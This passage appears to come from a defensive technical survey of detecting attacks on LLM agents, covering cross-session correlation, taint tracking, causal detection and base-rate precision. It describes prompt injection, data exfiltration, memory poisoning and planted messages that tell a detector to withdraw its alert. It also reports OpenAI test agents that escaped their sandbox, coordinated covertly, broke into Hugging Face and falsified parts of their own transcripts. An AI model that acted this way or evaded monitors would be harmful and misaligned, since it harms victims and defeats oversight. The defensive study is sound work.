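Neither copy of the machine reaches Alert. A longer session gap wouldn't help, because the detector groups events by ticket. Splitting the work among agents has the same effect within minutes. If a coordinating agent gives the query to one subagent and the email to another, and the detector treats each subagent's run as a separate session, each session again contains only half of the attack, which looks harmless by itself.

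An attack spread over several sessions needs something to carry it from one to the next, which here is the file. Azarafrooz lists other carriers, including an agent's long-term memory, a scratch pad shared by several agents, a database row, a job queue, and a human reviewer whose attention builds up over many tickets. A defender can monitor most of these. In a "mosaic" attack, however, the attacker asks hundreds of harmless questions and assembles the answers elsewhere, so the only links between the sessions inside the company are who asked and what they asked about.

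### Keys that outlive a session

The detector can run a second set of state machines, grouped by something both sessions share, which could be the file in the Monday and Thursday theft. The machine for customers.csv enters Saved on Monday and stays there as long as the file exists, so Thursday's email triggers an alert. With four bulk queries a day, the shop would have about 360 machines to store after 90 days, which is very little data.

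Using the shared file as the key also reduces false links. With four bulk queries a day and five outside emails an hour, a rule that matched each bulk query to any outside email in the following week would produce 4 × 5 × 168 = 3,360 chance pairs a day. But the key works only while the file remains recognisable, so if the agent copies the records into a new file or summarises them, the recorder has to note that the new item came from the old one.

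A credential is a better key when an agent reads a password in one session and uses it in another. It is nearly useless if many agents share a credential, because the detector then links all their work together. A destination suits slow exfiltration, because the detector can add up the customer records sent to one address over a month, whatever tickets they came from. The shop's catalogue printer would also soon reach a high total, so it would need an exception.

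### Links between agents and labels in memory

When a coordinator uses subagents, the framework can record the coordinator's identifier and the original request's identifier in every event. The detector then runs one state machine per original request, so the query and the email reach the same machine even though they came from different subagents. If the coordinator handles a whole morning's tickets as one request, this also links one customer's lookup to another customer's reply, so each ticket needs its own identifier. The framework can only link agents that it started itself.

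An agent's memory needs a different remedy because the text changes as it moves between sessions. Azarafrooz describes a secret setting that enters the system in one session, is rewritten as neutral prose in a weekly digest in a second, and leaves as an attachment to a status update in a third. If the memory stores labels such as "sensitive" and "untrusted source" with each entry, the attachment can inherit them.

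Much harmless work would also be labeled untrusted. A digest of 200 tickets contains text from customers, so everything the agent writes after reading it would count as untrusted. Under the information-flow policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested, agents completed only a third of ordinary tasks, even though the labels lasted for one task rather than for months. Somebody would need to review entries and clear labels that no longer matter.

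The defender could also keep a compact summary of past sessions instead of their full history. A state machine's current state is already an extreme summary, since "Saved, customers.csv" replaces any number of events, but it works only for attacks that somebody has described. For a more general summary, the defender could keep a limited number of the most suspicious messages and have a language model assess them together.

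| Remedy | Storage | Privacy | Typical false link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on file, credential or destination | One state per value, for weeks or months | A lasting record of who used or received what | Shared credentials and regular recipients |
| Links between agents | Two fields per event | Little beyond the log itself | Unrelated tickets in one batch |
| Labels in memory | A few fields per entry | Entries that point back to a customer's record | Labels that spread through summaries |
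| Compact summary | A fixed number of entries | Text from many people's sessions in one place | Harmless messages that look suspicious together |

The shop can reduce the privacy risk of a destination key by storing a keyed hash of each address, a code that lets the detector recognise the address again without keeping it in readable form. Hashing doesn't work for summaries, because a model that reads them needs the actual text.

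### A benchmark for attacks across sessions

In April 2026, Azarafrooz compared a compact summary with two simpler designs. The benchmark has 54 scenarios, averaging about 20 sessions each. Twenty-six scenarios contain one attack each, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request. A language model wrote the conversations from hand-made plans. Of about 1,200 messages, 109 carry part of an attack, or roughly four per attack.

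The scenarios exist in two versions. The second was meant to contain attacks that could be detected only by comparing several sessions. To create it, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the attack sessions that had looked suspicious by themselves, keeping details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. It had up to six attempts at each session and succeeded with 90 of 113.

All three detectors used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session alone and flagged the scenario if any session looked wrong. Another read every message from all sessions in order. The third, the compact design, read a buffer of at most 50 entries, ranked by how surprising each message was.

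| Detector | Original attacks found | Reworded attacks found | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-entry buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The detector without memory found all of the original attacks, so they are poor evidence that a detector needs memory. Rewording the attacks cut its detection rate by almost half, and the full-log detector did no better. Log length can't explain the full-log detector's result, because the longest log filled only 14.8% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz attributes the result to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages lose their effect among many ordinary ones.

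The buffer's lead over the full log is smaller on the attacks that matter most here, those in which no single session looks suspicious. The session-by-session detector found nothing wrong with any session in 12 of the reworded attacks. The buffer detected 6 of these and the full log 5. Of the other 14 attacks, which had at least one visibly suspicious session, the buffer detected 13 and the full log 8. All three detectors missed the same five attacks, including one that passes work through subagents and one in which several agents cooperate tacitly.

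It's also unclear how much memory such a detector needs. The attack scenarios contain only 22 to 40 messages each, so if one entry holds one message, a 50-entry buffer never had to discard anything. The gain may instead come from merging similar messages, from the ranking, or from differences between the buffer detector's prompt and the full-log prompt. A shop with thousands of tickets a month would have to choose which entries to discard, and the benchmark doesn't test that choice.

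The buffer lists messages by rank rather than by time, and the model gives one verdict per scenario, so the detection rates don't show whether a warning would have come before the harm. Frequent checks could also take a lot of computation. A model can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of its input, but on average only the first 44% of the buffer stayed the same between checks.

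Azarafrooz, who works for Intrinsec AI, calls the numbers directional because the confidence intervals overlap. The data are synthetic, Claude models judged the sessions and also reworded the attacks, and the buffer's code isn't public. The paper gives both 12 and 14 as the number of attacks in which rewording fully succeeded, but the detection results fit 12.

None of the three detectors is a state machine, and they read users' messages rather than tool calls. A model that reads logs can be manipulated by text in the log that is addressed to it. Some of the benchmark's attacks end with a message asking the reviewer to withdraw the alert, and a detector that does so is scored as having missed the attack. Such a message can't make a state machine that reads only event fields withdraw an alert.

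### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that first drew suspicion in mid-September 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group falsely presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security firm, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently.

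The attack was spread over many sessions and subagents. Azarafrooz writes that each step was harmless in isolation and only the overall course was malicious. A subagent's session in such a campaign contains a small technical task and a claim of authorisation, as does a genuine tester's session. A state machine that restarts for each subagent therefore has almost no evidence to tell the two apart.

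The sessions would still share the customer account that started them, and groups of them would share a target organisation. A model provider could count how many organisations one account probes in a month. Thirty is a lot, but a large testing firm may have that many clients, so the provider would also need proof that each client had agreed. Checking this outside the conversation would expose a false claim of authorisation.

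### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Some of the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The daily counts and stages below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the examples of events come from OpenAI's technical report.

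| Date | Actions | Main stage | Examples of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox, remote control | Administrator access on a test machine, internet traffic through an internal package server |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance | Checks of 14 exposed user credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through clusters and network | Data-processing workers run new commands and fetch instructions every five seconds |
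| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code | New workloads with high privileges, downloads of private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Exfiltration, persistence, cleanup | A change to a private code repository, an automated build |

The order resembles an ordinary attack state machine, with reconnaissance before wider access and exfiltration near the end. But neither company could have run that machine on its own logs, because the first stages took place on OpenAI's systems and on an outside sandbox. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and were active there for about two and a half of the campaign's four and a half days. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions afterwards from the agent's logs on a sandbox the agent had used, so a live detector would have had fewer events than the table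 suggests.

### Hundreds of agents without a common parent

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages through the package server. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

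The agents also delegated work to each other. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received tasks that traced back to it. OpenAI's software had started these agents as separate runs, so the delegation appeared only in their messages, and a record of parent and child runs would not have linked them.

The package server was a poor key for linking sessions, though an obvious one, because agents were supposed to use it to install software and the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Even a link between an agent that adds an item and another that reads it would often be false, because ordinary installations leave traces in the same shared cache. The credential didn't help either, because OpenAI had given many research workloads the same one and removed it from new workloads only on 5 and 6 July.

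The agents' own records may also be unreliable. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. A second record kept outside the agent's control would let an investigator check whether the agent's own record had been falsified.

### What raised the alarm

OpenAI had three alerts, two of them before the agents reached Hugging Face.

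| Date | What triggered the alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of network ports inside the research environment | Staff traced it to the test and the message board, and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An overloaded package server | Staff found a takeover of the server, shut it down and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | Staff stopped the tests and began containment by 20 July |

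The first two alerts involved the same test and server. Responders had already linked the first alert to the message board, but incident response leaders didn't grasp the board's importance when they dealt with the second. A case file keyed on the test or the server would have shown both findings to the same people. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Agents then reached the internet by another route on 8 July, 12 days before containment began.

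Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort security records and correlating several signals. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, after the agents had spread through several clusters over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Language models also helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

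On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and its investigators had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The credentials, the account and the server name connected events that no common session or agent identifier could have linked, but only after the two companies shared their findings.

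Some steps in the intrusion looked harmful on their own. After the incident, OpenAI tested some of the recorded runs with a review system in which a second model checks calls that need elevated permissions. In these preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI uses this system in products but had not used it in the evaluation. A good per-call check might therefore have caught much of this attack, but correlation was needed to establish that hundreds of runs and the incidents at two companies were connected.

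### Elastic's mapping

Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules already in its products. The rules look for signs such as a data-processing worker starting a command shell, access to stored credentials, and connections to unusual destinations. Elastic did this afterwards from public accounts, without replaying Hugging Face's records, and it disclaims complete coverage. The mapping therefore gives no detection rate and doesn't show that the rules would have stopped any of the attack.

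OpenAI's account also suggests a gap in rules that trigger when a worker starts an unexpected program. On 11 July, an agent first got a worker to disclose local files, including production credentials, without running any command. Such a rule would have had nothing to match until later that day, after the credentials had been disclosed. Elastic itself advises defenders to monitor identity systems as well as individual machines, since an intruder can reuse stolen credentials elsewhere. It also warns that campaigns run by agents produce a surge of alerts that someone has to sort.

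## What the order of tool calls does not reveal

Linking events across sessions shows a detector more of an attack, but it doesn't help distinguish the theft of the customer list from the manager's export. The two sessions contain the same calls in the same order and differ in who asked for the records and who received them. So far the shop has handled this with exceptions to individual rules. A detector can also examine the text of each call's arguments and result, or track where the data in the call came from.

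### Detection with and without the text

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the content adds. The study turns each session into a graph whose nodes are tool calls. Links join consecutive calls, as well as calls that appear to share data. Each node then gets one of two descriptions:

- The metadata description contains the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments, which is a short code that normally changes when they change.
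- The content description contains 768 numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and the result.

A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate harmless sessions from attacked ones. It needs the whole session, so it can support an investigation but can't block a call.

The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Eight language models produced its 605 harmless sessions, and one model, GLM-4-Flash, produced all 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker alters both the arguments and the results of tool calls in 81.9% of the attacks, only the results in 11.1%, and only the arguments in 7.2%.

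On tasks absent from the training data, the metadata gave an AUROC of 0.640, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Replacing the metadata with content raised it to 0.917 for GraphSAGE, a neural network that passes information along the graph's links, and simpler classifiers did as well or better.

| Classifier, using content | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
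| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |

The best detectors in this study, random forest and XGBoost, ignore the order of calls. Both combine many decision trees, and neither uses the graph. They receive only the average and maximum of each of the 768 numbers over the session's calls, so shuffling the calls would not change their output.

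The metadata figure is uncertain because it is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, and each run tested on only about 16 tasks. Zavrak claims that detection from metadata levels off near 0.64 whatever the classifier, but ran the tree-based classifiers only on content. A better metadata detector might therefore score somewhat higher.

The content figures may be too high for a different reason. Every attack comes from GLM-4-Flash and most harmless sessions don't, so a classifier that reads text could partly be recognising that model's style. A check showed that metadata can't identify the model, but the text might still contain clues. Testing only on GLM-4-Flash sessions would avoid the problem, but the dataset has too few harmless ones.

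### Why a random split flattered the metadata

The usual way to test a classifier is to divide the sessions at random into a training set and a test set. When Zavrak did this, the metadata detector's AUROC was 0.898. When Zavrak instead assigned whole tasks to one set or the other, it fell to 0.640, a drop of 25.8 percentage points. A detector that used content, and a different kind of graph network, dropped 10.1 points, from 0.992 to 0.891.

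A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets, and a classifier can recognise many tasks by their tools. Suppose the shop's training data contain 60 attacked exports and one harmless export, but mostly harmless replies. A classifier can then score well by flagging every session that contains write_file. It has learned to identify the task, which doesn't help on a new task. The hash of the arguments may make tasks easier to recognise, since different models doing the same task will often pass identical arguments.

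RAS-Eval has an average of about 47 attacked and 8 harmless sessions per task, which makes this kind of learning possible. Zavrak found a similar problem after adding harmless sessions from another agent framework. The best AUROC rose to 0.986, but the classifier may have learned to recognise the framework.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its tool calls have been misjudged in the same way. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a baseline using four simple numbers, including the step number and prompt length, perfectly separated attacks from clean runs on some test sets. It attributes this to how those sets pair clean and attacked versions of the same material. A defender who sees a near-perfect score should therefore check how well a trivial detector does on the same data.

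A random split can be fair if the shop's agent does the same five jobs every day, because the training data will include all of them. But that data would still need both harmless and attacked examples of each job. Otherwise, the detector may do little better than a list of tools, flagging every export and passing every reply.

### Attacks that do change the order

Zavrak explains that the metadata result is weak because most of the attacks change a call's inputs or outputs without changing which tools are chosen. A state machine that reads only tool names could find little in such sessions.

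The study also doesn't test order properly, because the links in its graphs run both ways. "Query, then email" and "email, then query" produce the same graph, although the shop's attack machine treats them very differently. The figure of 0.64 is therefore good evidence that tool names reveal little about altered arguments and results, but it provides almost no evidence about attacks that add steps or put them in an unusual order.

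Some attacks do require a particular order. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in the agent's long-term memory. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that use a visible memory tool to look up where to send something. For a poisoned memory to redirect an email, the agent has to call the memory tool before the mail tool. A two-step state machine can detect this sequence from the tool names. The number of false alarms would depend on whether the agent also looks up genuine addresses this way.

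Results on ATBench, the safety-labelled dataset that Cho and colleagues also used, are consistent with this. Its sessions are short, typically two or three calls, and its attacks are subtler. The best content classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.784, flagging 61.3% of attacks and 21.1% of harmless sessions. Cho and colleagues reached 0.894 with features that included how surprising each step was. The two tests were set up differently, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that content always matters more than sequence.

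Content classifiers also have trouble with attacks that alter only a tool call's arguments, which matters for the shop. In one run on RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE detected 86.9% of attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 21 of 57 that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path or identifier with another barely changes the meaning of the text. Similarly, a thief's email address looks like a customer's, and the two differ in where the agent got them. Praetor's limits on free text also have trouble telling them apart.

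### Labels that follow the data

Data-flow tracking, also called taint tracking, records this directly. As in FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, a label spreads from the source of the data to anything the agent makes from it, and a rule checks the labels when something is about to leave. If S(e) is the set of labels that event e introduces, and D(e) is the set of earlier events whose data it uses, then its full set of labels is

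L(e) = S(e) ∪ ⋃ L(d), taken over all d in D(e)

In the theft, the file and the email both inherit the label "all customers" from the query. The rule can then check only the email, because the label carries the information that the attack machine stored in its Read and Saved states.

A single label for sensitive data would be too crude, since it would also cover an ordinary reply about an order. It's more useful to record whose data it is. The shop can then write:

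```
ALLOW outside_send s IF
    every customer whose data s contains is its recipient
    OR (a manager requested s
        AND its recipient came from the supplier list)
```

| Email | Whose data it contains | Who asked | Recipient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen list | All customers | A stranger | The stranger's address | Block |
| Catalogue export | All customers | A manager | Printer, from the supplier list | Allow |
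| Reply about an order | One customer | That customer | The same customer | Allow |
| Return label for the kettle | One customer | That customer | The same customer | Allow |

This separates the theft from the export, although their tool calls have the same names and order. Like the earlier exceptions, it depends on correct ticket and supplier records. It also can't detect a planted request in the manager's ticket to send the printer something the printer shouldn't have.

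State machines can use the same labels as input to check the origin of text, while still tracking steps, approvals and counts themselves. For example, the shop could make the privilege escalation machine match only if the creation of a token depends on text from outside the company. An administrator's own request to replace a token would then no longer match, but a request planted in a web page still would.

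### Deciding what depends on what

D(e) is hard to determine because a language model doesn't record which earlier text it used. One solution, used by Zavrak, is to link two calls if the beginning of one result, or one of its first few words, reappears in a later call's arguments. This works for identifiers and file names that the agent copies exactly. The method skips long results to avoid chance matches. A full customer list is a long result, so the method could miss the most important link in the theft.

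FORGE takes the opposite approach and assumes that everything the model has read may have influenced what it writes. This blocks much ordinary work, such as the email with the kettle customer's return label. Matching text produces fewer false alarms, but data can lose its labels when the model restates it in its own words.

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) studies attacks through third-party skills, which ClawSentry also inspects. Most of its tests concern how malicious skills enter a repository and get chosen, but its runtime test used workflows built from individually harmless skills. A monitor tracked labels and checked a policy before every tool call. The attacks used unauthorised tools, moved sensitive data to places it shouldn't go, or combined safe steps into an unsafe sequence.

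| Measure | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reached their final step | 100% | 23.0% |
| Unauthorised operations blocked | Not applicable | 87.0% |
| Labels tracked correctly | Not applicable | 66.67% |

The percentages 87.0% and 23.0% add up to more than 100%, presumably because the first row counts attacks and the second counts operations. The fall from 100% to 23.0% is large, but the undefended system had no checks, so any monitor that blocked some attacks would have done better. Badhe and Tiwari attribute the remaining successful attacks to lost labels. They don't report how many attacks this test included, and an accuracy of exactly two thirds could come from very few cases. They also give no false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether the monitor would have allowed the manager's export.

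A comparison with the same policy but no labels would be more informative. Some of the blocked operations used tools the skill had no permission for, and a per-call check can catch those without tracking data.

### Asking what caused the action

Labels show that a harmful email contains customer data and that the agent had read a stranger's text, but not that the text caused the email. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, a detector meant to establish this causal link. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to create an access token and send it to an attacker. The agent reads the issue, opens the settings and then the token page, creates the token, and sends it in a web request.

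CausalTrace turns the recorded run into a causal graph with three kinds of link:

- Data dependency means that one step uses another's output, as when the web request contains the new token.
- State enablement means that one step makes another possible, as when opening the token page lets the agent create a token.
- Trust transfer concerns trust passing from one step or source to another, and here a stranger's text gets the benefit of the user's own access rights.

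The detector then asks whether the harm would still have occurred without the injection. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose method it uses, this means estimating

P(harm | do(injection = blocked))

The "do" stands for an intervention that removes the injection and leaves everything else in place. An ordinary conditional probability is based on runs that happened to contain no injection, which may involve different users or tasks. If the harm was likely in the actual run and becomes unlikely after the intervention, the injection probably caused it.

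For the shop, removing the planted instructions from the stranger's ticket also removes the bulk query and everything after it. If a manager's ticket quotes a customer's complaint, removing the quotation leaves the request for the export in place. The method can therefore distinguish sessions with identical tool calls, but it depends on identifying which text to remove. Removing a customer's whole ticket also removes the ordinary reply, so causation alone can't justify an alert. The action must also be harmful or outside what the user asked for.

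This is difficult because, as Schneider noted, a single run doesn't show what would have happened with different input. A causal graph estimates the missing run, but the estimate can only be as accurate as the links in the graph. Running the agent again without the suspicious text would be a more direct test, but it takes time, and the model's output may differ even with the same input.

CausalTrace also recovers the path of the attack. It traces forwards from the injection to everything it influenced, and backwards from the harmful action to everything it depended on. The steps that appear in both traces form the attack chain, so an analyst doesn't have to read the unrelated calls in between.

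Mothukuri and Parizi built CausalBench, a dataset with labelled causal links. They evaluated the detector on crowdsourced runs, existing agent benchmarks, and real and semi-real scenarios. In the abstract of *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*, they claim strong detection, better results than detectors that look for suspicious content, and recovery of most links in the attack chains, but they give no figures. The shop would most need to know the false-alarm rate on harmless work that resembles an attack, since the method is meant to separate the two.

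### What reading the content costs

A detector that reads arguments and results has access to the same data as the agent, including the customer list. Zavrak concedes that where privacy rules forbid this, a metadata detector with an AUROC of 0.64 may be the only one available. Labels partly solve the problem, because the recorder can pass on "all customers" without the text itself, but somebody still has to trust the recorder.

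A label isn't always enough, for example when somebody must judge whether a summary contains personal information. Sending the text to a large model on another company's servers for checking would disclose any such information to that company. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a system designed to do most of this checking locally. TokenWall intercepts text just before it enters the agent's memory, changes its permissions, reaches a tool or leaves the system. It records the text's source, its destination and the permissions involved, then applies fixed rules to these fields to block clear violations. A small model on the local machine judges the rest and may allow the transfer, block it, remove the risky part or ask a person. Only uncertain or high-impact cases go to a larger model.

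They compared TokenWall with other defences on 88 attacks against a personal assistant. The table gives three of the results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Referred to a person | Time per attack case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGuardrails, treated as rule-based | 45.5% | 0.0% | 0.67 seconds |
| TokenWall | 12.5% | 33.0% | 16.9 seconds |
| ClawKeeper, which uses a model as a watcher | 14.7% | 69.3% | 64.3 seconds |

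TokenWall leads ClawKeeper by only two attacks, but it was almost four times as fast and referred fewer than half as many cases to a person. On 38 harmless cases, it let 37 through and added an average of 0.69 seconds. A shop's customers wouldn't notice that delay, and the owner would probably accept a 17-second delay on a suspicious email.

The local model accounts for most of the saving. Without it, the share of attack cases that went to the larger model rose from 15.9% to 94.3%, and the time per case rose to 74.7 seconds. Without the larger model, 20.4% of attacks succeeded. The design reduces disclosure but doesn't end it, because the larger model receives the original text of the cases sent to it.

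Reading content also exposes the detector to planted instructions. A language model can follow these instructions, whereas a decision tree can only misclassify the text. This risk affects both TokenWall's auditor and AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to compare an agent's reasoning with the user's goal. TokenWall limits the risk by describing the user's intention only from trusted records and the user's own requests, and by treating web pages, documents and tool results as evidence to examine. This keeps a planted sentence out of the stated intention, but some risk remains because the auditor still has to read it.

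A defender can restrict the model further by limiting its output to labels from a fixed list, such as "contains personal data", and leaving the decision to the rules. If planted text causes the model to mislabel a file, the rule about approved recipients still applies. The defender also has to decide what happens when the model gives no usable answer. TokenWall blocks the transfer if its auditor times out or returns a malformed report. This protects the customer list, but a fault in the auditor can also stop the agent's ordinary work.

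## How detectors perform when attacks are rare and tools are new

TokenWall stopped 1 of 38 harmless cases. At that rate, a detector would stop about 26 harmless sessions a week if the shop's agent handled 1,000. Whether the owner would accept that depends largely on how many of the 1,000 are attacks, and most tests of detectors contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a shop is likely to get.

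### From a detection rate to a pile of alerts

Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are attacks, depends on the share of sessions that are attacks (π), the detection rate (T) and the false-positive rate (F). In N sessions, a detector raises NπT true alerts and N(1 − π)F false ones, so

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacks and the detector catches 80% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 16 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so its precision (the share of alerts that are real) is 62%. Increasing the false-positive rate to 20% raises the number of false alerts to 196 and lowers precision to 7.5%. The table gives the precision for other attack shares, also assuming 80% detection.

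| Attack share | 20% false positives | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |

A detector that flags a fifth of harmless sessions still looks fairly good on a test set that is half attacks. The real share of attacks for most agents is unknown, but it is probably closer to one in a thousand than to one in two.

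AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of sessions that are attacks. In Zavrak's tests, random forest and XGBoost had almost the same AUROC, but random forest flagged 19.1% of harmless sessions and XGBoost flagged 7.1%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, their precision would be about 9% and 21%, respectively. The approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues ran on AgentDojo would have a precision of about 5% at the same attack share.

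The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per session, because a detector that judges every call has many chances to flag a harmless session. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of harmless sessions with 20 calls. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Praetor broke 2 of 100 harmless tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.2–7.0%. If it catches 98% of attacks and 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 50% at the measured rate, but ranges from 22% to 91% across the interval. A defender who sees no false alarms in *n* harmless sessions can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

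### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

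He then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive. A detector that catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of about 66%. Lowering its detection rate to 70% reduces the precision only to 58%, but raising its false-positive rate to one in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He found that several published detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high by this standard, although a few came close.

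The shop's detector classifies sessions instead of single records, so attacks make up a larger share of its inputs and its false-positive rate doesn't have to be as low. If one session in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 80% of attacks, half of its alerts are real at a false-positive rate of 0.08%. That is still far lower than most rates measured for agent detectors.

Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the person who reads the alerts. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. An operator may then ignore the alerts even when there are few enough to investigate.

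### Sequence rules and scanners

Low attack rates are a particular problem for sequence rules whose steps also occur in ordinary work, such as the memory poisoning rule, which looks for a memory lookup followed by a send. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that a detector using only the structure of an agent's operations caught 98% of attacks but flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs, including every one that consulted memory before sending. If 1% of runs were attacks, between 1.7% and 3.9% of the detector's alerts would be real.

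Checking whether the recipient was an outsider didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that a match from such a detector isn't enough by itself to justify blocking. It suggests passing matches to a check of content or intent, but doesn't test the precision of that combination.

Scanners that check individual calls or tools don't necessarily do better. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's mcp-scanner, which applies fixed rules to the descriptions of MCP tools. The test covered 731 sessions with a confirmed harmful effect and 1,140 in which the attack didn't take effect. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the harmful sessions and 16.3% of the others, so it did no better than picking sessions at random.

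A trained XGBoost classifier in the same test caught 86.2% of harmful sessions with at most 1% false positives. At a 2% attack share, that implies a precision of at least 64%. However, 1% of 1,140 sessions is only 11, and the researchers set the cutoff on the test sessions, while a defender has to set it before the attacks arrive.

### A retest with rare attacks

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry and Zavrak's classifiers. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal runs. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The paper's search for evaluations followed no formal protocol, so it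 may have missed relevant work.

They then ran tests of their own, but not on the published rule systems. Praetor's state machine, for instance, might do better or worse than anything in their results. They used six detectors:

- A behaviour model uses ten features, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the results.
- A combined model adds how often the agent called each tool.
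- A sequence model, a small neural network, reads the tool names in order along with the same ten features.
- A text model uses word frequencies in the full text of every step.
- A step-embedding model turns each step into numbers that represent its meaning.
- AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request.

Abbasi and colleagues built the first four themselves. The step-embedding model is their reimplementation of DriftNet, a published design whose code isn't public. For AlignmentCheck, they used Meta's released prompt with two language models they chose, the open Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5.

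The main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic runs with 103 tools in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. For the trained detectors, the researchers set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not change it afterward. AlignmentCheck has its own rule and flags a run if the model flags any step. The table shows how each detector would perform if 2% of runs were attacks.

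| Detector | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
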